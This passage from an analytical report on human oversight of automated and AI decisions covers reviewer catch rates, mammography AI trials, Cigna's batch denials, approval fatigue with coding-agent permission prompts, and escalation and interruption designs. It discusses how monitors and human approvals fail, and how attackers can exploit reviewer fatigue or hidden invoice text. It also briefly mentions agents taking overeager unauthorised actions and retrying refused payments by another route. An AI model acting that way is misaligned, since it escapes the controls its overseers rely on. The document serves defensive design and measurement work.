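The *catch rate* is the share of wrong AI outputs that a reviewer notices and corrects. The *wrongful reversal rate* is the share of correct AI outputs that she changes to a wrong decision. Suppose the model recommends 1,000 refusals, of which 50 are wrong, and the officer overturns 30 of the wrong ones and 10 of the correct ones. Her catch rate is 30/50, or 60%, and her wrongful reversal rate is 10/950, or about 1%. The bank now makes 20 wrong refusals instead of 50, but it also makes 10 loans it should have refused. Whether the review was worth her time depends on how much each kind of mistake costs.

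The bank can't work out either rate from how often a reviewer agrees with the AI. This officer agrees 96% of the time, but so would a colleague who overturned 40 refusals at random, and that colleague would catch about 2 of the 50 mistakes and reverse about 38 correct refusals. To measure the rates, the bank has to know which outputs were wrong. It can wait for later events to reveal the errors, pay an expert to decide a sample of cases from scratch, or plant known errors among the real files.

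Gaube and colleagues describe a very demanding standard for oversight, "synergy", in which people step in when the AI is wrong and leave it alone when it is right. This requires a high catch rate and a low wrongful reversal rate. Reporting only one of these rates can make reviewers look better than they are, since overturning every decision gives a catch rate of 100%.

### Breast screening: a score that sets the scrutiny

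The best evidence for using an AI score to decide how closely people look comes from mammography. MASAI, a Swedish trial, compared standard screening, in which two radiologists read every examination, with a procedure in which software first scored each examination from 1 to 10. According to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*, one radiologist read the examinations that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10.

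*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the trial's final results. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to one procedure or the other. Their main measure was the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers that screening did not detect and doctors diagnose before the next round or within two years of the last one. This is a better test than the number of cancers found, because a programme can raise that number by detecting harmless cancers, whereas interval cancers include the ones it missed.

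There were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, a ratio of 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The trial tested whether the AI procedure was at most 20% worse, and the upper end of the interval falls just inside that margin. This supports the conclusion that the AI procedure is not much worse on this measure, but does not show that it is better. Sensitivity, the share of cancers that screening found, was higher with AI (80.5% against 73.8%). Specificity, the share of healthy women whom screening correctly cleared, was 98.5% in both groups.

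*European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel's position paper, reports that the trial also cut reading workload by 44%, with 6.4 cancers detected per 1,000 women against 5.0. Some accounts quote 6.1 and 5.1. Those figures come from an interim analysis of the first 80,033 women, in which the difference narrowly missed statistical significance, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning.

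Radiologists in the AI group also had the software's help in detecting suspicious findings, so the trial tested that help together with the rule about one or two readers. A hospital that copied only the rule could not count on the same sensitivity. A software update can also change who gets a second reader, even if the rule stays the same. *Performance across different versions* compared the version used in MASAI with a newer one and found that the share of screen-detected cancers with a score of 10 rose from 87.1% to 93.5%. With both versions, about 45% of interval cancers scored 10, so more than half would have scored too low to get a second reader.

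### The German prompt to look again

PRAIM, the study by Eisemann and colleagues, tested a different design at 12 German screening sites between July 2021 and February 2023. The software tagged examinations that looked clearly unremarkable as "normal", and two radiologists still read them. It also had a "safety net". A radiologist first read the images without seeing anything the software had marked as suspicious. If she judged them unsuspicious but the software had rated them highly suspicious, an alert marked the region and prompted her to reconsider. She could accept or reject the suggestion.

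The analysis covers 461,818 women, 260,739 of them in the AI group. After statistical adjustment, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without, an increase of 17.6% (95% confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%). They also recalled slightly fewer women for further tests, 37.4 per 1,000 with AI and 38.3 without.

The result depends heavily on that adjustment, because PRAIM was not a randomised trial. Radiologists chose for each examination whether to use the AI viewer, and the AI group ended up with a larger share of examinations tagged "normal". The unadjusted detection rates were 6.4 with AI and 6.0 without, and the unadjusted recall rate was higher with AI, at 44.5 against 38.4. The researchers corrected for who had read the images and what the software had predicted, and a placebo analysis, which should have shown no effect, gave a result near zero. That is reassuring,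 but it is weaker evidence than MASAI's randomisation, and the software's makers co-wrote the study. Much of the increase in detection also came from ductal carcinoma in situ, an early non-invasive form. For invasive cancers the increase was 7.8%, and the confidence interval includes zero.

This problem affects the safety-net figures less, because they describe what happened after each alert. Radiologists saw an alert in 2,233 examinations and accepted it in 1,077, which led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses. About one alert in eleven therefore led to the diagnosis of a cancer that the radiologist had been about to miss, although a second reader might have caught some of these cancers anyway. The safety net's catch rate is unknown, because nobody knows how many cancers remained among the 1,156 alerts that radiologists rejected.

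The study comes closer to measuring a wrongful reversal rate. The software tagged 154,891 examinations in the AI group as "normal". Readers overrode some of these tags and recalled 1,905 women, of whom 20 had cancer, or one in 95. The other 1,885 amount to a wrongful reversal rate of about 1.2%, if a recall that leads to no cancer diagnosis counts as a wrong decision. If the software's "normal" tags had been final and nobody had read those images, the calculated detection rate would still have been 16.7% above the control group's, and the recall rate 15% below it. Whether finding 20 cancers justifies 1,885 recalls without a cancer diagnosis and the time spent reading some 155,000 examinations is a question of values, on which the women concerned and a hospital's finance department might disagree.

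PRAIM's alert could only turn a "normal" reading into a suspicious one. In Anthropic's classifier, by contrast, a fast filter examines each risky action and the model reasons at length only about those it flags, so this second stage can only clear flagged actions. In Anthropic's tests, the filter alone blocked 8.5% of harmless actions and missed 6.6% of overeager ones, meaning dangerous steps that the user had not authorised. Adding the second stage cut false blocks to 0.4% but raised misses to 17%, because it also cleared some actions that the filter had rightly flagged. (The company had only 52 real overeager actions to test on, so the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%.) Similarly, a bank that reviews only refusals can find people it should have lent to, but not loans it should have refused.

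### Signing without looking

ProPublica, an American investigative newsroom, reported in 2023 on how the health insurer Cigna refused certain claims. The company kept a list of the tests and procedures it accepted for each diagnosis. When a claim didn't match the list, the system prepared a denial, and a company doctor signed it in a batch with others. Former employees said the doctors signed without opening the patients' files, and one recalled that a batch of 50 took about ten seconds. According to internal records, doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. One doctor denied 121,000 claims in those two months. Even if she had done nothing else for 40 eight-hour days, she would have had less than ten seconds for each claim.

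Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and disputed that its doctors denied claims without examining them. Cigna says on its website that it automatically pays 94% of the claims that go through this process, and that the process only matches codes, without algorithms, AI or machine learning. If that is right, these were not AI-influenced decisions, because the software applied a fixed list that people had written. They are still good evidence about review, since a doctor who signs fifty denials in ten seconds would do no better at reviewing a neural network's output. The 94% figure doesn't show how many of the denials were wrong.

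A Maryland physician had a $350 blood test for vitamin D deficiency, which confirmed it. Cigna refused to pay, saying the test was not "medically necessary", and then rejected his appeal, this time because his records showed no earlier deficiency. An outside reviewer overturned the refusal seven months after the test. Review after the fact worked for him, but he had to ask for it twice, and a Cigna document estimated that only 5% of people would appeal.

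The reporting also suggests that empty review can lead to denials that would not otherwise happen, as well as let mistakes through. A proper medical review could cost a few hundred dollars, so it made sense for Cigna to pay for cheap tests without looking. Once a doctor's signature cost almost nothing, Cigna could save money by denying those claims. In 2014 the company considered adding a nerve test to the list. It had been paying every claim for the test, and it estimated that it would now deny more than 17,800 a year and save about $2.4 million, so it added the test.

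Ben Green, a scholar of government technology, makes a similar argument in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021). Governments worry that an algorithm may be inaccurate, biased or inflexible, so they require a person to oversee it. Green holds that people can't reliably do what these policies expect of them, so the harms remain, but the requirement reassures people. Agencies then adopt algorithms that would otherwise have met more resistance, and they can avoid accountability when something goes wrong. On this view, a useless reviewer is worse than none, because her presence stops people from asking whether the agency should use the algorithm at all.

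Green accepts that the argument depends on its first step, since oversight that worked might be a reasonable compromise between the benefits and the risks. The mammography studies show that a closer look can work, but they involved specialists reading images, and missed cancers come to light within a couple of years. A benefits official may never learn that she wrongly turned someone away. Green's case is therefore strongest against rules that require human oversight without requiring anyone to measure which errors it catches. Even a good catch rate would not fully answer that case, because correcting individual files leaves the algorithm as biased as before.

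An American court has so far considered the Cigna process only at a preliminary stage. The health plans required a medical director to decide whether care was necessary. Cigna argued that its doctors met this requirement because they were the ones using the software. In 2025 Judge Dale Drozd refused to accept that an algorithm could decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button", as Courthouse News quotes him in *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims* (2025). He let part of the lawsuit go ahead without deciding whether the allegations are true. The two sides were still gathering evidence in August 2026, when they filed a *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026). They proposed giving the plaintiffs until 29 October to ask the court to let them sue on behalf of a class of policyholders.

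### Approval fatigue

Cigna's doctors apparently had no file in front of them. Users of coding agents can read the command that the agent wants to run, but many stop doing so. *Approval fatigue* sets in when someone has approved so many prompts that she no longer pays close attention to them. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that the AI companies Anthropic and Perplexity both call it a core weakness of approving each action separately. Researchers at Google DeepMind expect attackers to exploit it by wearing the reviewer down or giving her a harmless-looking summary to approve.

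Users of Claude Code approve 97% of its permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026); an earlier article by the company gave 93%. As with the loan officer, a high approval rate alone proves little, since most commands are safe. The same users reject 39% of the plans the agent submits before starting work, so they are evidently willing to disagree with it. But people reject plans for many reasons, including taste, so the higher rejection rate doesn't show that they catch more errors in plans than in commands.

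A controlled study gives the missing number. Anthropic had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid testers, who worked on coding tasks in an environment built for the purpose. They knew that someone was evaluating them, but not on what. Partway through, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. (Approving it did no harm.) The testers refused it in 143 cases, a catch rate of 13.6%. The company's classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. From the published totals one can work out how the two overlap:

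| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed |
|---|---|---|
| **Tester refused** | 137 | 6 |
| **Tester approved** | 800 | 110 |

Adding these testers to the classifier as a second check would have raised the number of dangerous commands stopped from 937 to 943. The testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after fifty or more prompts. This drop could reflect fatigue, but the testers who got through fifty prompts may also have been hastier from the start.

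Anthropic published these results to justify a product change that replaces most prompts with the classifier by default. The testers had no code of their own at risk, and people protecting their own work might do better. The article also doesn't give the testers' wrongful reversal rate. Still, a catch rate of 13.6% for clearly dangerous commands is much too low to call such prompts a safeguard. Anthropic supports the finding with data from real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Of those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with the classifier. That comparison is weaker evidence, because users chose their own mode and a model graded the harm.

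Tired users also switch the prompts off. Among Claude Code users, 62% have at some point turned off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions begin with the checks disabled. An organisation that counts only the prompts its staff answered will miss how often they switched prompts off.

Mitchell and colleagues think boredom is only part of the problem. They collect research suggesting that long use of automated systems weakens the skills that supervision requires, such as noticing anomalies and thinking a problem through unaided, and they sum this up as "oversight degrades the overseer". They also hypothesise a feedback loop. Developers often treat a user's approval as a sign that the agent did well, and train later versions on it. If tired people approve whatever reads smoothly, training may favour confident summaries that are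 easy to skim, which then make the next reviewer even less careful. Some of the evidence on skills is limited, including a study of brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with AI, which the paper calls initial.

### Whether better design can raise the catch rate

People may review badly because companies have designed the task badly. A coding agent may show a user dozens or hundreds of prompts a day, almost all of them harmless. In PRAIM, the safety net alerted radiologists in fewer than 1% of examinations, after they had formed their own view, and about one alert in eleven led to a cancer diagnosis. The radiologists spent a median of 99 seconds on those examinations, compared with 16 seconds on the ones tagged "normal". Radiologists and coding agent users differ in training and in what is at stake, so the alert's design can't explain all of the difference in how they review. PRAIM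 is still a real example of people changing their minds when a rare, well-targeted prompt gives them a reason to.

The decline from 17% to 5% in Anthropic's study also suggests that people would pay better attention if they saw fewer prompts. But reducing prompts would have a limited effect on its own, since even the freshest testers missed about five in six dangerous commands.

Developers have started to move away from yes-or-no prompts. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* lists several alternatives, including reviewing a whole plan before the agent starts, flagging irreversible actions, and redirecting an agent partway through a task. Amazon's *Bedrock Agents* lets a company choose between simple confirmation and handing control to a person, who can change the details of the action or add context before it runs. In the invoice example, the clerk could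 correct the account number herself instead of only approving or rejecting the payment.

Mitchell and colleagues would redesign the reviewer's job as well as the screen. They propose, among other things, that reviewers record their own decisions before seeing the AI's, that agents group related actions so reviewers can judge them together, and that employers enforce breaks, rotate staff and have them regularly do the work without AI. They would also bar anyone who gains from an approval from acting as the reviewer, and drop targets that reward speed. Cigna, by contrast, sent its medical directors a monthly scorecard of how many cases each had handled.

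The paper partly agrees with people who expect better tools and explanations to solve the problem. But it argues that an explanation can itself be wrong, and can increase trust in an output that doesn't deserve it, and that no interface cures the fatigue of a long shift. This seems right, but it only supports the claim that better tools and explanations are not enough. The paper offers no trial showing that its full set of measures is enough. It also reports early evidence that users dislike the designs that make them rely less on AI, which gives a software company a commercial reason to leave those designs out.

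Anthropic's own advice shows that the matter is unsettled. Anthropic still recommends that users review the agent's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to production infrastructure (the live systems a business depends on). The classifier would easily have outperformed its testers, so the advice makes sense only for a different kind of review, in which a competent person reviews few actions and has enough time. An organisation that follows the advice should find out whether its reviews meet those conditions.

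Planted errors are the most direct method, and Mitchell and colleagues recommend them. The bank could put 20 refusals it knows to be wrong into an officer's files, hold back the letters, and count how many she overturns. If she catches 12, her measured rate is 60%, but with so few cases the true rate could be anywhere from about 39% to 78%. One month's result is too noisy to judge one officer by, so the bank would do better to pool results across the team. Pooling also eases a worry the paper raises about all such monitoring, which is that it is a form of workplace surveillance. Officers who know that their pay depends on the planted files will learn to look for them.

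## Escalation: moving the decision to someone else

*Escalation* transfers a decision to someone with more authority or expertise. Unlike a review, it changes who decides. If a loan officer keeps missing the same kind of wrong refusal, it may be better to have someone else decide those cases than to give the officer more time with the files.

Escalation differs from asking for advice in whose answer stands if people disagree. If a loan officer asks a fraud specialist for an opinion but is free to ignore it, the decision is still hers. She has escalated the case if she must follow the specialist's answer, even if the specialist ranks below her. A machine can also hand over a decision, as with the "escalate" outcome in Singapore's SAFR framework.

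### Two people at the same level

Article 14(5) of the EU AI Act is a borderline case of escalation. It covers remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database. Under the current text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, an organisation may not act on a match unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. Like most of Article 14, the rule will apply from December 2027.

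The rule requires joint confirmation, which is closer to a second review than to escalation. An operator can no longer act on a match alone, but the decision doesn't move upward. Neither of the two people confirming the match has to be senior to the other or know more. Recital 73, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, allows the system's own operator to be one of them, and suggests that automatically logging their separate checks could be enough. If they disagree, the organisation can't act on the match, and paragraph 5 provides nobody to settle the matter. An organisation that sent disagreements to a senior examiner would be adding its own escalation step.

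Requiring two people to confirm a match reduces false confirmations but increases wrongful rejections. Suppose each person confirms 20% of false matches and rejects 5% of true ones. If their errors are independent, the pair will confirm only 4% of false matches but reject almost 10% of true ones. Two colleagues with the same training who look at the same blurred image will probably make some of the same mistakes, so they would confirm more than 4% of false matches.

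The requirement does not apply when it is disproportionate under EU or national law for use in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum, where a false match can deprive someone of their liberty.

### From a machine to a person

In the invoice example, an escalation from the agent to a person would go like this:

1. The agent proposes to pay 18,400 euros and submits the proposal to the payment system.
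2. A fixed check finds that the account number on the invoice differs from the one in the supplier register.
3. The payment system holds the transfer, and the agent can no longer release it.
4. The system sends the case to the treasury supervisor.
5. She phones the supplier on the number in the register and decides. She may pay, refuse, or correct the account number and then pay.
6. The payment system carries out her decision and records it.

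The decision passes to the supervisor at step 3. If the agent could still pay by another route, the supervisor would only be giving advice. An agent might also split the invoice in two, or resubmit it to a different supervisor after a refusal, simply because it is programmed to retry failed tasks. The payment system should attach the supervisor's answer to the invoice instead of the request, so that anyone who receives a second request can see the earlier refusal.

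*AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*, guidance from Amazon's cloud-computing business, AWS, describes one way to build the hold. The workflow issues a digital token and pauses. A separate approval application shows the case to the reviewer, then returns the token with a result of success or failure. The application holds the credentials to do this, so the reviewer doesn't have to operate the workflow directly.

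### When handing over is worth the cost

Escalating every payment would waste the supervisor's time, so a machine needs a rule for when to hand over. In the classic paper *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (1970), C. K. Chow worked out the best policy for machines that read printed characters, which could either guess an unclear letter or leave it to a person.

Let a correct answer cost 0, a wrong answer cost 1 and a handover cost c. If the machine's best answer has probability p of being right, then giving that answer has an expected cost of 1 − p. Handing over is cheaper when 1 − p is greater than c, or in other words when

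p < 1 − c.

Suppose the agent classifies invoices as genuine or fraudulent, a mistake of either kind costs 2,000 euros, and an escalation costs 100 euros in staff time and delay. Then c is 100/2,000, or 0.05, and the agent should escalate whenever its best answer has less than a 95% chance of being right. At 97%, deciding alone has an expected cost of 60 euros, which is less than the cost of escalating, so the agent should go ahead. At 92% the expected cost rises to 160 euros, so it should escalate.

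In practice, the two possible mistakes rarely cost the same. If the 18,400-euro invoice is fraudulent, paying it loses the whole amount, whereas rejecting a genuine invoice might cost 300 euros in fees and time spent apologising. With a 97% chance that the invoice is genuine, paying has an expected cost of 552 euros and rejecting has one of 291 euros. Both exceed the 100 euros that an escalation costs, so the manufacturer should escalate. In the previous example, 97% was high enough to decide without escalating, so a single confidence threshold for all payments is hard to justify unless the payments are of similar size.

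### Counting the person's mistakes

The 100 euros cover the supervisor's time but not her errors. Chow's rule uses one fixed cost for every handover, although a person may be excellent at some cases and poor at others. *Learning to defer*, an approach that Madras, Pitassi and Zemel named in *Predict Responsibly* (2018), takes this into account by also estimating how likely the person is to be wrong on a case of that kind. If that probability is h, and mistakes cost the same whoever makes them, the machine should hand over when

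1 − p > c + h.

Suppose the supervisor misjudges 1% of invoices with domestic bank accounts and 10% of those with foreign accounts. Handing over then costs 120 euros for a domestic invoice and 300 euros for a foreign one. If the agent is 92% likely to be right, deciding alone costs 160 euros, so it should escalate the domestic invoice and keep the foreign one. It keeps the foreign invoice because handing it to this supervisor costs more, not because the agent is good at foreign invoices, so the manufacturer may have chosen the wrong recipient. A specialist who costs 110 euros per case and errs 2% of the time would lower the cost of a handover to 150 euros, which would make escalation worthwhile.

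Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues tested this idea in medicine in *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral to clinicians* (2023). Their system, CoDoC, used the diagnostic AI's scores, clinicians' opinions and true diagnoses from past cases to learn at which scores the AI was more reliable than the clinicians. It did not need the images. On historical data from British breast screening, CoDoC produced 25% fewer false positives than the usual double reading with arbitration, missed the same proportion of cancers, and reduced clinicians' workload by 66%. For tuberculosis, it produced 5% to 15% fewer false positives with three of the five commercial AI systems the researchers tried.

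These results are retrospective, so the clinicians gave their opinions during ordinary work, without being told which cases were difficult for a machine. Clinicians who saw only deferred cases might read them more carefully or tire faster. The method also requires the right answers to past cases, which a bank does not have for applicants it refused.

### Why confidence is not enough

Both rules need p to be the real probability that the machine is right, but the machine supplies only a confidence score. A model is *calibrated* if its answers with 97% confidence are right 97% of the time. If they are right only 92% of the time, the agent will decide alone in cases it should have handed over. When a language model writes "I am 97% sure", the number is itself generated text and may have little to do with how often the model is right.

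Even a calibrated confidence score can fail as a trigger for escalation. Suppose an agent gives 97% confidence to each of 1,000 invoices, of which 900 have familiar bank details and 100 have new ones. It is right about 891 of the first group and 79 of the second, or 970 in total, so its calibration looks perfect. But 21 of its 30 mistakes are among the 100 invoices with new bank details. If only invoices below 95% confidence are escalated, none of the mistakes reaches the supervisor. A rule that escalates every invoice with new bank details would give the supervisor a chance to catch those 21.

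Confident mistakes are also hard to recognise from the output. *AI Assurance*, by Badagi, Sen and colleagues (2026) at the software consultancy Thoughtworks, describes AI failures that lead to wrong answers "visually indistinguishable from correct ones". They assert this without measuring it, but it fits the invoice example, in which the agent could write as tidy a matching report for a forged invoice as for a real one.

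If the same language model reads an invoice and judges how risky it is, an attacker can influence both the payment and the judgement by hiding text in the invoice. AWS therefore advises companies to use fixed rules to determine which actions need approval. A language model may contribute an assessment, but companies have to check it with the fixed rules.

### Triggers that do not depend on confidence

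An agent can be 99.9% sure that an invoice is genuine and still lack permission to pay it. Some escalation triggers therefore have to depend on the action itself rather than on the agent's confidence.

If a rule prohibits an action, escalation makes sense only when the recipient has the authority to grant an exception. A treasury supervisor might be able to approve a payment above the agent's limit, but she can't authorise one that the law forbids, such as a payment to a sanctioned company. The system should refuse that payment outright and perhaps tell her about the attempt.

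Irreversible actions deserve escalation even when they are usually right, because the organisation may be unable to correct a mistake. AWS recommends the strictest approval for financial transactions, deleting data and sending messages outside the company, which are all hard to undo. It would let an agent read data without approval. It also recommends considering circumstances such as the time of day, the frequency of requests and recent anomalies, so an agent's fortieth payment since midnight might be held back even if a single payment at noon would go through.

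*Unclear permission* is harder to detect. Suppose the agent is allowed to "keep supplier records up to date", and a supplier emails new bank details. Whether the permission covers bank details depends on what the manufacturer meant, so the agent can't find out by collecting more facts about the supplier. The system can still detect when no rule covers an action or when two rules conflict, and either can trigger escalation. The person who answers should also correct the rules so that the same question doesn't come up again.

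In *Think Before You Act*, Bandara, Gore and colleagues (2026) propose leaving more of this to the agent. In their design, a language model consults the organisation's rules before each consequential action, then proceeds, corrects its plan or escalates. The rules have four layers, covering the organisation, the workflow, the individual agent and the situation, and an action must satisfy all of them. They argue that agents that reason about rules comply more robustly than agents with only an external filter, much as employees who have absorbed a company's rules behave better than those who only fear getting caught.

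The comparison with employees is weakest on reliability, which an escalation rule needs most. As Bandara and colleagues acknowledge, the model can reach different verdicts on the same question in different runs, and planted instructions can manipulate it. Suppose an agent correctly escalates a forbidden payment in 90% of runs. Over three independent attempts, there is a 27% chance that at least one payment will go through. An agent's judgement is still useful for spotting unusual cases that no rule covers. A sensible arrangement would let the agent add escalations but never cancel one that a fixed rule requires.

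Too many triggers will flood the supervisor with requests, so companies often let her approve some types of action in advance. AWS advises limiting each advance approval to a specific command, set of parameters or resource, and making it revocable. For example, she could approve payments to a supplier of up to 5,000 euros into a specified account. That would remove many routine requests, but a new account number would still trigger an escalation, which wouldn't happen if she had approved all payments to that supplier.

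### Amazon's disputed sign-off rule

In March 2026, Amazon appeared to adopt escalation on a large scale. Its retail website had suffered four serious incidents in a week, including a six-hour failure that kept shoppers from checking out. According to The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code*, which relays a Financial Times report, junior and mid-level engineers then had to get a senior engineer's sign-off for all AI-assisted code changes.

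Amazon denies introducing new approval requirements for engineers working with AI tools, and says the Financial Times corrected some of its initial claims. According to the company, none of the incidents involved AI-written code, and only one involved an AI tool, when an engineer followed inaccurate advice that the tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki.

The evidence for the sign-off rule is an internal email from Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president responsible for the systems behind Amazon's online shop. Rogelberg (2026), in *‘Proceed with caution’*, reports both the Financial Times' description of that email and the company's denial. Roytburg (2026), in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*, cites other documents that suggest Amazon was worried about AI. An early version of a briefing listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in the incidents, but someone deleted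 the reference before the meeting, according to the Financial Times. CNBC reported that Treadwell also planned "controlled friction" for changes to the most critical parts of the site. Amazon therefore probably increased its scrutiny of some changes, but the report of a senior sign-off rule remains disputed.

NDTV, citing Business Insider, describes a 90-day "code safety reset" covering 335 critical systems, with two reviews required before each deployment. This report and Amazon's denial could both be true if the requirement depends on which system a change affects and not on whether the engineer used AI. Two reviews would resemble Article 14(5) more than escalation, unless one reviewer had to be senior.

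The affected system is probably a better trigger for escalation than the use of AI. If Amazon's account of the wiki incident is right, a sign-off rule for AI-written code would have missed the change, because the AI only gave advice. A rule for all "AI-assisted" changes would have flagged it only if the engineer had mentioned the tool. Deployment software can check automatically whether a change affects the checkout page. None of these accounts gives figures on whether senior engineers would have caught the mistake.

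### What a complete escalation specifies

"Escalate to treasury" leaves a lot open, such as who decides when the supervisor is on holiday. A complete rule settles five things in advance, shown here with invented details for the supplier payment:

| Element | What the rule settles | The supplier payment |
|---|---|---|
| Recipient | Who has the authority and knowledge to decide | The treasury supervisor |
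| Information | What she needs to decide without searching for it | Both account numbers, the phone number from the register, the amount, the due date and the reason for the escalation |
| Deadline | When her turn ends | Two hours after the system notifies her |
| Deputy | Who decides if she doesn't | The deputy treasurer, who has one hour |
| No answer | What happens if neither responds | The payment stays on hold and goes to the finance director on the next working day |

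AWS would also send the reviewer the agent's reasoning, its data sources and the likely consequences of the action, with the key factors highlighted. A fluent explanation might sway the supervisor, so she could see the facts from the register first and open the agent's reasoning only after forming a view.

The deadline has to leave the deputy enough time to act. A two-hour limit is useless if the bank's last payment run is in ninety minutes. The deputy also needs the same access and authority as the supervisor, which is worth testing before the supervisor goes on holiday. If both regularly run out of time, the manufacturer has more escalations than its staff can handle, and shorter deadlines won't help.

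### A missed deadline

Suppose the agent proposes the 18,400-euro payment at 14:00 on a Friday, the day the invoice is due. The system holds the transfer and notifies the supervisor, who is on a train without a signal. Her deadline passes at 16:00 and the case goes to the deputy. He phones the supplier, but the office has closed for the weekend. His deadline passes at 17:00. The payment stays on hold, the system records both missed deadlines, and the finance director finds the case at the top of her list on Monday morning.

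If the contract charges 8% annual interest on late payments, three days' delay costs the manufacturer about 12 euros. Releasing the money on Friday could have lost all 18,400 euros. Waiting is therefore cheaper as long as the chance of fraud is above roughly one in 1,500, and a changed account number surely raises it above that. A supplier who badly needs the money by Friday would weigh the delay differently. AWS likewise recommends a safe fallback when nobody responds, typically blocking the operation.

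If the payment is instead released when the deadline passes, the agent can act unless someone vetoes it. A fraudster could exploit this by sending the invoice on a Friday afternoon, when staff might not see it before the deadline. Some companies may still be tempted to release the payment so that absent staff don't hold up the business.

But blocking is not always the safe choice. If a hospital's system can't classify a patient's urgency and no nurse answers, leaving the patient unclassified could be the most dangerous option. It would be better to treat the case as urgent until someone looks at it. The bank might hold a loan refusal letter while it waits for the credit manager, but if the applicant needs the money by Friday to buy a flat and nobody answers until Monday, she loses the flat just as if the bank had refused her.

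## Interruption: stopping a decision before it takes full effect

The payment system escalates the case by passing it to the treasury supervisor. It also holds the 18,400 euros, which is an *interruption*. An interruption stops or suspends a decision or action before it takes full effect. It doesn't need a second decision-maker. For example, the system could hold all payments for ten minutes while it reloads the supplier register, then send them without asking anyone.

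Stopping an action only preserves the chance to change the outcome and does not improve the decision behind it. A stop helps little if it comes too late or if nobody uses that chance.

### Five ways to stop

| Form | What happens | What ends it | The supplier payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause | Work stops where it is | The problem is settled, or a time limit runs out | The transfer waits while the system checks the agent's permissions again |
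| Deferral | The action waits for a named condition, with a deadline | The condition comes true, or the system decides again at the deadline | The transfer waits until the supplier register has finished updating |
| Block | The action does not happen | Only a new proposal | The system refuses to pay a company under sanctions |
| System stop | One agent, or all of them, can no longer act | Someone restarts them | The treasurer cuts the agent's connection to the bank |
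| Rollback | The system reverses a step that is already complete | The earlier state is back, or nearly so | The system restores the old account number in the supplier register |

Rollback counts as interruption only while the larger decision is unfinished. For example, restoring the old account number interrupts a fraud if the system does it before the payment leaves, but it counts as repair once the money has gone.

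Tallam (2026), in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, proposes a design for supervising company agents with six basic responses, called "interruption primitives": pause, escalate, narrow, modify, defer and rollback. "Interruption" has a broader meaning here than in the table. Escalating transfers the decision, narrowing lets the agent continue with less authority, and modifying rewrites the action before it goes ahead, for instance by replacing the new account number with the registered one. Tallam argues that the six cover every response a company needs, but acknowledges that this is not a formal proof. The list includes a block only as an indefinite pause, and it has no separate command for stopping everything, which a manufacturer with forty agents running would probably want.

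Tallam's pause and deferral are almost the same, since both hold an action until a condition is met, but they differ when time runs out. The agent resumes when a pause expires, whereas after a deferral the system decides again, and often pauses or escalates. Anyone who sets a time limit on a pause is therefore letting the agent act unless someone vetoes it, perhaps without meaning to.

### Where a system can stop an agent

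Tallam identifies seven points at which a supervising system can step in. For the supplier invoice, they are:

1. *Plan formation*: the agent plans to check the invoice and pay it.
2. *Context retrieval*: it reads the invoice, the order and the supplier register.
3. *Tool selection*: it chooses the bank-transfer tool.
4. *Argument generation*: it fills in the amount and the account number.
5. *Action commit*: the instruction leaves for the bank.
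6. *Output return*: the bank's confirmation comes back.
7. *Audit emission*: the system seals the record of what happened.

The fifth point is the last at which the system can stop the payment without undoing anything. The system can learn the most at the first point, because it can judge the whole plan before any of it happens. But while all agent programs allow a check at the fifth point, few let an outside system inspect the plan. Most companies can therefore add a last-moment stop today but would struggle to catch a harmful sequence before it starts.

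Tallam built the core of the decision engine and tested it with a simulated agent and simulated infrastructure. The engine worked out the agent's authority correctly in all 5,000 randomly generated chains of delegation, and took an average of 5 to 15 microseconds per decision. Other tests checked whether its records were complete and resistant to tampering. None of the tests measured how often stopping a decision prevents harm. Tallam leaves a full evaluation on a live agent benchmark to future work and suggests starting with AgentDojo, which has 97 tasks and 629 security tests.

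Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing Embodied Agents*, came closer to measuring that, though also in simulation. They placed a supervising layer between robot-controlling agents and their proposed actions, and ran 1,000 randomised trials. When conditions drifted during a task, agents without the layer always carried on unsafely, while agents with it did so in 22.2% of cases. Simpler designs that only checked actions beforehand filtered them equally well but could not detect a problem once an action was under way. A real factory could produce faults that the simulation left out, so the 22.2% is better evidence that stopping midway helps than of how much it helps.

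### One payment at three moments

Suppose the manufacturer's payments account is short of money, so the agent has to make two linked transfers. It moves 18,400 euros from the reserve account to the payments account, then pays the supplier.

*Before approval*, a stop only delays the payment. Neither transfer has happened, so there is nothing to reverse, and the supervisor can still refuse, correct or approve the payment.

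*Between the two transfers*, the money is in the payments account but the supplier has not received it. The system can move it back unless another payment run has already spent it. If the agent had instead paid the supplier first and planned to refill the account afterwards, stopping between the two steps would leave the account short, and that evening's wages might bounce. A workflow is therefore easier to interrupt if the reversible steps come first and the irreversible one comes last.

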